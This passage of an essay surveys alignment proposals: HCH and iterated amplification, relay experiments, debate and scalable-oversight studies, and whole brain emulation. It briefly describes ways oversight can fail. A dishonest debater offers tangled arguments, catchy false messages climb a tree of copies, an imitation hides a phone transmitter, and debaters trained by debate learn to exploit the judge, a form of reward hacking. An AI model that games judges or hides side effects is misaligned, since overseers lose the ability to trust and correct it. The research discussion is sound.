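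On safety, Yudkowsky argued that the goodness of the parts doesn't carry over to the whole. If decent people operate the pieces of a computer and none of them knows what it is calculating, their decency has no effect on the result. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that it did. He thought a system becomes dangerous when something inside it optimizes for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search, in which case "we're back to square one".

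He also considered cases where the copies have to use a theory they can't understand. If the theory contains a hidden optimizer built to subvert them, he argued, the optimizer has to compute how to do so, and a group that can break that computation into pieces can find it. The scheme's safety therefore depends on how much cognitive work people can split up, which also determines how capable it is. Christiano proposed to settle the disagreement with experiments.

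In autumn 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before someone new took over. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them altogether and solved four. A chain of 41 people failed on one puzzle, probably in part because nobody found a bug in a single line in their ten minutes.

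This is weak evidence about HCH. The players were inexperienced, many of the puzzles got little attention, and people worked one after another instead of splitting the problem into a tree. One participant remembered making good progress when the notes gave a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, but at other times needing all ten minutes just to read. Ought's experiments in 2019 did use trees, but Ought ran them to improve the setup rather than to collect results.

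John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the failure was predictable. In a deliberately uncharitable 2022 post, he renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that ordinary companies already show how badly people split up intellectual work. He wrote that most bureaucrats are trying to help, but their organizations are still incompetent because coordination is scarce. In the comments, he described how this could also make HCH unsafe. A copy far down the tree might ignore its task and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is catchy enough, each copy that reads it passes it up, whether or not it is true. A huge tree would contain many such messages, and the catchiest would reach the top.

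Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, objected that economists usually explain waste in organizations by their members' conflicting interests, and that copies of one person have the same interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who basically wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Rohin Shah had a different reason for hope, which was that one model fills every position in an AI version, so designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, while a human organization has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if so much depends on it, it should be central to the proposals and people should test it. He seems right, since Shah's argument gives a reason why large numbers of copies might do better than a company, and the relay players had no chance to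 develop such a way of cooperating.

### What debate and amplified oversight keep

According to Wentworth, Christiano had by then mostly gone back to more foundational research. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, still lists "something to align to" among its research needs. This should be a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, though it can be slow and impractical. HCH was meant to fill this role, but ARC's description doesn't require the function to involve human copies.

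Other researchers kept the practical aim of giving people enough help to judge an AI more capable than they are, which they call scalable or amplified oversight. Much of this work uses debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs defend opposing answers, and a human or a weaker AI decides between them. In a debate about the drought, one AI could give an answer with the ten subanswers that support it, and the other could pick one subanswer to dispute. After five rounds, they would reach a narrow question that Ana can settle in an hour. She would follow a single path through the tree and not have to consider the other 111,105 questions.

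The shortcut works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. A dishonest debater may give an argument so tangled that neither side can say where it fails, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a new form of debate in 2025 to reduce that risk. The mathematical guarantees for debate also tend to assume that the human's few judgments are sound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) covers a person checking a single model and allows for human error. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, and the user must supply both rates.

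Experiments so far have mostly found benefits from one level of help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second criticize the solution, and a weaker third judge whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Letting the solver and critic answer each other added no measurable benefit, so these experiments give little support to the idea that deeper exchanges help more. However, the judge could see the whole problem in these tasks, and depth may matter more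 when it can't.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is closer to HCH in spirit. It has the models work together, rather than compete, to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. However, Engels and colleagues (2025), whose results Elasky and colleagues summarize, compared four kinds of oversight and found that debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but every kind succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to the overseer.

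Human judges have benefited too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects. They chose the judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. Reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above guessing, since each question had only two possible answers. Hearing from a single AI adviser, who argued sometimes for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one, did not help. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

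Debate can also be used to train models. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton and colleagues (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores without doing what its trainers want. In another 2026 study they cite, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Carro and colleagues also let groups of judges discuss their verdicts, which tests something like Wentworth's worry about messages that spread because they are catchy. In groups of similar judges, those in a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than those in a minority with the wrong answer corrected theirs, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse groups. Ana's copies would all have the same blind spots, so this evidence suggests that an HCH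 made of several different people might be safer than one made only of Ana.

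## From 2018 to 2026: are these schemes uploading by another route?

Iterated amplification begins by training a model to answer questions roughly as Ana would. In 2018, a critic asked Christiano why anyone would need to go further. The critic argued that a trusted team of fast uploads could stop other AIs from arising and work out what to do next, and that an assistant able to stand in for Ana seemed to need technology close to uploading. Engineers with such an assistant could make many copies of it and leave the remaining problems to the copies, much as supporters of the uploads-first plan had hoped to do with uploads.

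Christiano replied that the first step needs nothing like uploading, only training a model with reinforcement learning, perhaps combined with imitation, which people could already do. The assistant doesn't have to be at human level, and he expected it to be better than people at some things and worse at others. The critic pointed to Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, in which the trained agent behaves as the human would have behaved and keeps the important aspects of what the human values. Christiano agreed that the wording was sloppy. The critic answered that human values are so complex that anything preserving the important ones would be human-like. Christiano said the assistant wouldn't contain most of those values but would try to help its operator get what they want, whatever that turned out to be.

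Christiano is right about the technology. An assistant that helps Ana draft a ruling doesn't need her sense of fairness if it can ask her. The critic's argument applies when an assistant has to act for Ana in her absence, because the assistant then needs a good model of what she would say. The critic also asked whether a single living human who answers every question about values would become a bottleneck for any complex plan. Amplification should help, since assistants help Ana decide, but they still have to recognize which of their own decisions she would care about.

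### What an exact copy would guarantee

Yudkowsky saw more promise in exact copying than Christiano did. He argued in 2018 that a perfect imitation of a person is exactly as well aligned as that person, while ordinary training gives no such assurance. Suppose engineers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The program might also use the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals, and checking that it solves the cube won't reveal that. A perfect imitation of a person who wouldn't hide a transmitter in her work wouldn't hide one either.

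Imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program can beat the Go master Shusaku without being able to copy his style well enough to fool a scholar. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to reproduce what it does. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to imitate a human exactly would probably be smarter than any human, so its makers would have to trust a superintelligence before they could get the trustworthy copy. If the imitation is less exact, its safety depends on the kind of error. A copy that differs from Ana only in being five IQ points duller is probably still safe, but one that merely seems like Ana to everyone who talks to it could be hiding anything that people can't detect.

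Christiano accepted most of this. He didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and wasn't relying on it. He hoped to use informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer, produced by amplification, checks an agent's actions for harmful side effects and can see its internal reasoning. He also wanted methods for worst-case reliability, which would find the situations where an agent is most likely to behave badly, or show that it won't. An imitation could then make many mistakes and be less useful without becoming dangerous. He called both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would largely conclude that he was doomed.

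This answers the charge that iterated amplification is really a form of uploading, but it also gives up the main attraction of uploading, which is that people would trust an upload of Ana because it is so like her. Their trust in Christiano's assistant would have to depend on someone having inspected it.

### Learning a person from brain recordings

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (Wyeth, 2025) tries to get an exact copy of a person. Wyeth treats uploading as proof that a more intelligent mind can be aligned with a less intelligent one, since a faster copy of a person would probably still care about the original. He then suggests that uploading may be essentially the only way to achieve such alignment.

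Wyeth's position combines two claims, sufficiency and necessity, each with a weak and a strong form. Weak sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, and strong sufficiency is the claim that the two can be almost perfectly aligned. Weak necessity is the claim that it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person without an emulation of that person at its core. Strong necessity is the claim that a perfectly aligned successor has to be an emulation. Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency, thinks strong sufficiency is approximately true of some people but not others, and finds strong necessity plausible. He knows of no airtight mathematical argument either way, and concedes that a truly selfless altruist might be a counterexample to necessity.

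If weak necessity is true, Christiano's 2012 goal may also lead to uploading, because an AI that predicted Ana's eventual judgment accurately enough would end up running something like Ana. But the AI won't always need that much accuracy. For example, the AI that rationed water to protect the wetland did well because it chose something Ana would approve of whichever view she came to hold.

Wyeth designed his training method to address another of Yudkowsky's arguments. Predicting Ana well generally takes more computation than acting like her, because a simulation only has to produce one thing she might say, while a predictor has to estimate how likely she was to say it. Training a model to predict her might therefore produce what Yudkowsky calls an alien actress, a mind smarter than Ana that plays her part. Wyeth accepts the argument but notes that the two tasks are equally hard if what the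 model can see fully determines the person's behaviour. He would therefore give the model recordings from Ana's brain along with her surroundings. At first, the model could almost read her choice from the recording. As training went on, the recordings would come from further and further before the choice, so the model would have to reproduce more of the thinking in between.

He would train this model from scratch, so that a failed attempt would be unlikely to start out much smarter than the person. He says the biggest obstacle is that the recordings have to contain everything about the outside world that affects the person's behaviour. If Ana's phone rings and the model has no record of the call, it has to learn to predict both Ana and her callers. He also expects emulations to fall increasingly behind AI that developers train without these constraints, so the plan would be much easier if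 governments could pause more dangerous research.

One reader of the proposal worried that people could keep large numbers of emulations on private servers and do anything to them undetected. The emulations couldn't rise up against a government, so the government would have little reason to keep protecting them. Another reader had met powerful people who seemed to place no value on others, and thought a faithful copy of such a person would be as dangerous as a hostile AI. Wyeth proposed emulating more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms. That works only if no copy gains a decisive lead over the rest, and unequal access to computing power could easily produce such a lead.

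Another reader thought that a fast copy would soon stop sharing its original's values, since his own values had changed in ten years. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes. But he wrote in his post that an emulation would have to keep studying its original to stay aligned, and that strong alignment would probably decay into weak alignment.

The longest dispute was about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. If there are facts about how to turn a person's confused preferences into well-defined ones, an AI might use them without emulating the person, and an emulation might never discover them. Wyeth doubts that such facts exist, because he thinks a person's values are about as complex as their mind. He also said his plan doesn't depend on this, since emulations that survive the arrival of advanced AI would have plenty of time to work on the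 question. This seems right, because the plan only requires emulation to be sufficient, and the claim that it is necessary serves only to rule out rival plans. But the critic also feared what an emulation with mistaken values might do with the resources of whole stars, and extra time doesn't help if the emulation acts before it has finished thinking.

### Scanning a brain

Scanning a brain directly would avoid having to learn a person from their behaviour. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an AI safety researcher known as davidad discussed his plan for doing this with Sandberg and others. He thought it might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Technicians would slice a preserved brain, expand the tissue elevenfold in each direction so that light microscopes could show fine detail, and use machine learning to turn the images into equations for the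 brain's activity.

Swelling turns about 1,400 cubic centimetres of tissue into 1.9 cubic metres. A microscope that covers 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second would need

1.9 ÷ 10⁻¹⁴ = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds

or about six million years. Finishing in ten years would take around 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000 each come to $120 billion. Davidad estimated that X-ray imaging might need only $3 billion of equipment, but X-rays can't distinguish many kinds of protein, and he thought the proteins mattered. People react too quickly for chemicals to diffuse far in the brain, so he reasoned that fast thinking must depend on the synapses, where neurons connect, and on electrical activity across cell membranes. Proteins in those membranes control the electrical activity, and there are probably dozens of importantly different kinds. He put the chance that measuring them would be a serious obstacle at about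 70%.

Readers objected that the thinking needed for AI safety research takes hours or weeks and permanently changes the brain's connections. One imagined a mathematics olympiad champion uploaded at the door of the exam room with those connections frozen, and thought the upload might still do well in the exam. Another replied that the champion had become good at such problems through months of practice, and that an upload that couldn't learn a new subject the same way would be little better than a language model.

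Davidad agreed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thought they might still be useful if hard thinking can be split into small pieces, but he was very unsure whether it can. HCH relies on the same assumption. An upload that soon forgets everything is much like one of the short-lived Anas, so this plan would need HCH to work before its uploads could do long research. Davidad added that he didn't think even uploads that could learn would save the world, which was partly why he was no longer pursuing the idea.

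The case that emulation research does net harm depends on what happens if a project only partly succeeds. On this view, solving nearly all the problems would be wonderful, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. If researchers used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, each filled gap would make the emulation more capable without making it much more human, because it is easier to train a part that works than one that works as the human part does. Leaving out the slow processes behind learning would reveal less to AI developers, but it would also remove most of what makes an emulation useful.

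Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agreed about projects that aim at whole emulation but defended mapping the brain's wiring. He was most interested in the regions that produce innate drives such as compassion. Developers don't need to understand those regions to build a capable AI, but they might to build a kind one. The size of the harm also depends on the budget. The LessWrong user djbinder estimated in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The argument from harm is therefore stronger against a crash programme than against research on today's scale.

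### Emulation and AI in 2026

In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made by the HHMI Janelia research centre, Google and others. People soon connected simulations based on the map to video games, and one commenter worried that they were torturing a virtual fly. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explained that nobody had uploaded a fly. The map records how many connections run between neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. In the simplest simulations, every neuron has the same properties and researchers adjust a single constant by trial and error, which is enough for some simple behaviours. The simulated fly that played a rhythm game made little use of what it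 saw. It had trained on one track and couldn't play others.

Researchers have had the complete wiring of *C. elegans*, a one-millimetre worm, for nearly four decades and still can't emulate it faithfully. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the MIT researcher Davy Deng concludes that wiring alone doesn't contain enough information. The institute reports that mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. Stanford researchers have announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), they will train a model on data they plan to collect over five years. This approach is closer to imitation learning than to copying one person's brain.

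In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons optimistically estimated that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one would cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He allowed that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. djbinder thinks that even the human emulation would be a generic brain with frozen connections, not a particular person who can learn.

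The hardware is a problem too. Each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, chips used to run large AI models, and would cost around $40,000 an hour. djbinder expects it to run at no more than about five times human speed, because the chips have to synchronize after every tiny step of simulated time. At that speed, the four-year lead in Salamon's example would give twenty years of thinking time rather than four thousand.

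AGI will probably arrive well before emulation. djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is in the late 2040s. Spending on the scale of today's AI investment could bring emulation forward, but djbinder doubts that anyone will spend that much before AGI arrives.

Advanced AI could speed up emulation, but technicians would still have to grow neurons, test the method on mice and process a human brain. djbinder estimates that this would take six months if everything goes well, and more likely over a year. Emulations could then matter mainly if governments had halted further AI development. He gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that such a halt would be politically possible, or 1% for both. These are rough guesses, but emulation is very unlikely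 to come first without a long pause, so uploads-first now looks like a plan for what to do during one.

### The three kinds of overseer compared

| | 2012 definition | HCH | Real uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One person remembers their whole reflection | Each copy starts afresh and passes on only its answers, or pointers in strong HCH | Depends on emulating how the brain learns |
| Running time | As long as the person wants | A short time for each copy, with any number of copies | About one to five times human speed on foreseeable hardware |
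| Technology needed | Detailed records of a person, and an AI that can reason about a result it can't compute | None for the definition; training needs a person, a model and reliable ways to inspect it | A detailed brain scan, the rules by which neurons change, and thousands of chips |
| Trust in the person | They must stay sane and wise through a very long reflection | They must be careful for an hour, and their copies must work well together | They must handle power well, and the copy must be accurate |
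| Moral status | Nobody exists to be harmed unless the AI runs a detailed simulation | The copies are hypothetical; the status of a trained model is uncertain | Possibly the same as the original person's |

If HCH were run with real uploads at $40,000 an hour each, the 111,111 Anas who considered the drought would cost about $4.4 billion, or $900 million at five times human speed. Each of them would also come to an end after an hour's work. A trained model is attractive partly because it is meant to give similar answers without that expense and without ending any uploads.

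Engineers can test uploads, which is a clear advantage over the person in the 2012 definition. But tests lasting days may not reveal a fault that develops over months. Drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change a person's thinking and personality, so djbinder suspects a slightly inaccurate emulation might be effectively drunk or insane. He also doubts people should trust even a perfect copy more than an AI, since researchers can see more of a language model's internal states and will have tested it far more thoroughly. That comparison depends on how well the testing works. Ana's record as a judge is still evidence of how she behaves when she has power, and a new AI has no comparable history.

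The measures that would make uploads safe are also the hardest to defend if uploads are conscious. Shulman's plan, for example, relies on testing copies in staged situations and deleting them regularly. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that conscious emulations would probably be vulnerable, and that this has received too little attention. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that acceptable AI development has to avoid both unaligned systems and the mistreatment of systems that merit moral consideration. Shulman's copies agree to deletion in advance, which helps, but a copy that has worked for a month may have changed its mind. There is also no accepted test for whether an emulation is conscious.

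Using emulations to train a system that needs less compute wouldn't remove the problem. Engineers might have to run an emulation of Ana through years of experience to collect enough examples of how her thinking develops over the long term. An AI with the 2012 goal could do the same, without anyone choosing it, by simulating her in enough detail to be confident of her verdict.
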